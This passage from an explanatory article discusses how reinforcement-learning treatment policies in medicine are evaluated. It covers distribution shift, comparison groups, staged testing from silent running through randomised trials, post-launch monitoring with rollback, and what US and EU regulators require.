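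Choosing settings at random was acceptable here because a few minutes at a weak setting mainly lets symptoms return. No hospital could choose vasopressor doses at random for patients in deep shock. The learned controllers ran for only about 15 hours in total across the four patients. Most symptom measures showed no significant difference from constant stimulation, but with so few sessions, a real loss of symptom control could easily have gone unnoticed.

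The incontinence trial also had a distribution shift in age. The 150 patients in the training data averaged 54 years old, with a standard deviation of 7.5, while the 16 men in the trial averaged 67.6. If ages in the training data were normally distributed, only about six of the 150 patients were at least as old as the average trial participant. Older men may recover more slowly or tolerate less exercise, and the policy had few examples to learn such differences from.

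Leaks became less frequent, but 11 of the 16 men had had surgery within the previous three months, and the problem often improves within a year without an app. The reward was based on whether patients kept to their training and avoided abrupt changes. It did not include leaks, so a policy could score well without reducing them. Fan and colleagues present the improvements as exploratory and draw no conclusion about whether the app caused them.

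### What a comparison group adds

*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports a randomised trial that shows why a comparison group matters. One group received text messages whose type and timing a learning program had chosen, a second received messages at random, and a third received only a question about their mood. Depression scores fell by an average of 25 per cent across the trial, but the program's group did no better overall than the others. Without the other two groups, the researchers might have credited the program with the whole improvement.

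People with mild depression did improve more with the program. The researchers found this only in an analysis they had not planned, so it needs to be tested in a new trial. People who received only the mood question answered more of the messages than the other two groups, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Trials of this kind are easier to run than trials of drug doses because a badly chosen message usually does little harm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large randomised trial. A team would need good evidence of safety before it could ask patients or their families to join a sepsis trial.

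### Testing in stages

Zhao proposes gathering that evidence in stages, each exposing patients to more of the policy's influence. After tests on past records and in other hospitals, the policy would run silently, then advise doctors under supervision, then be tested in a controlled trial. Monitoring would continue as long as the policy was in use.

| Stage | What it can reveal about coverage | What it leaves unknown |
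|---|---|---|
| Silent running on live data | How many new patients are unlike the training data, and which measurements are missing when a decision is due | What happens if anyone follows the advice |
| Supervised advice | Where patients go next when doctors accept the advice | The effect of advice that doctors reject |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on outcomes, including in states that the policy's own choices produce | The effect in rare states |
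| Monitoring, with rollback | New gaps as patients and practice change | Small harms, until many patients have suffered them |

In silent running, the program receives each patient's data as it arrives, but nobody at the bedside sees its recommendations. This would have exposed the incomplete emergency department data within days and at no risk. It also shows how often the policy disagrees with doctors and how much evidence underlies each disagreement. But the patients still receive the treatments their doctors choose, so silent running, like a second hospital's records, can't show how patients would have fared under the policy when it disagreed with their doctors.

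Wang and colleagues tested their policy in several stages before their trial. They first compared it with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients, measuring both against doses agreed by three specialists. The policy's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, against 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, specialists who did not know the source of each plan then preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctors' in about 65 per cent of comparisons. Finally, doctors at the bedside reviewed 40 of the policy's plans and found about 70 per cent acceptable at first.

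This approach was cautious, but all three stages measured whether the doses looked right to doctors. Specialists can catch a dangerous dose, but they are less able to judge whether an unfamiliar one would work better, because they have no experience of it either.

When doctors supervise a policy's advice, patients are treated according to the policy for the first time, but only where the doctors agree with it. In the insulin trial, doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of recommendations. If a patient's treatment involved ten recommendations and each had that chance of adoption independently, treatment would follow the policy throughout for only 36 per cent of patients. The outcomes therefore depend on both the policy and the doctors. Doctors are also likely to reject the strangest advice, which often has the least data behind it, so this stage provides the least evidence about the recommendations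 that most need testing. Supervision is also not a complete safeguard, since doctors in the Imperial College simulation failed to stop some unsafe advice.

A randomised trial can measure the combined effect on survival, but it may have to be very large. If the policy changes treatment for only a quarter of patients and raises their survival from 80 to 85 per cent, the overall gain is 1.25 points. Detecting that gain would take more than 14,000 people per group, about 16 times the 900 needed if every patient's chances rose by five points. Enrolling only patients for whom the policy and the doctor disagree would reduce the number, if doctors were willing to accept either treatment.

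Even a large trial includes few patients in rare states. If 1,800 patients are split into two equal groups and one in 100 reaches a given state, only about nine patients in each group will reach it. A good average result could therefore hide harm in the states where the training data were sparse. Researchers could report these states in advance and exclude them, leaving those decisions to doctors.

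### Monitoring and rollback

A policy that passes a trial can still face situations its training data doesn't cover later, as patients, staff and treatments change. Zhao recommends tracking the treatments the policy suggests, its uncertainty, the quality of incoming data, how often doctors override it and how different groups of patients fare. A marked change should lead to a review, a new test, or a return to an earlier version or to usual care.

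A hospital can detect changes in its patients much sooner than changes in their survival. If the death rate rose from 20 to 25 per cent, it would need roughly 500 patients for a good chance of distinguishing the rise from bad luck. If the share of patients outside the training data rose from 2 to 10 per cent, about 60 would be enough. A hospital that set a limit on this share before launch could suspend the policy long before the extra deaths became noticeable. But it would also have to monitor survival, because the same measurements can come to mean something different, as the organ failure scores apparently did in the steroid study.

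Using a policy also changes the records that its next version will learn from. If doctors accept nine recommendations in ten, the new data will contain few examples of other treatments, and positivity will become harder to satisfy with each round of training. A hospital could keep some variety in the data by randomizing patients between treatments that doctors consider equally good.

### What regulators require

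Regulators require parts of this process. Before Gao and colleagues could test their controllers on patients, they needed an experimental-device exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and approval from an ethics board. US rules require manufacturers of devices on sale to describe the intended patients and to report deaths and serious injuries the devices may have caused. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some devices.

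The European Union's Medical Device Regulation likewise requires manufacturers to specify the intended patients and to collect and review data on a device's performance throughout its life. The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for how well a high-risk system's training data represent the people and setting it is intended for, but these do not yet apply to medical devices.

Stating which patients a policy is intended for does little to ensure that the training data cover them. "Adults with sepsis" would include people with cancer, people recovering from heart surgery and many others whom the data barely represent. Reports of individual injuries are also unlikely to reveal these gaps, because many patients in septic shock die despite good care, and a doctor whose patient dies has little reason to suspect the recommended dose.
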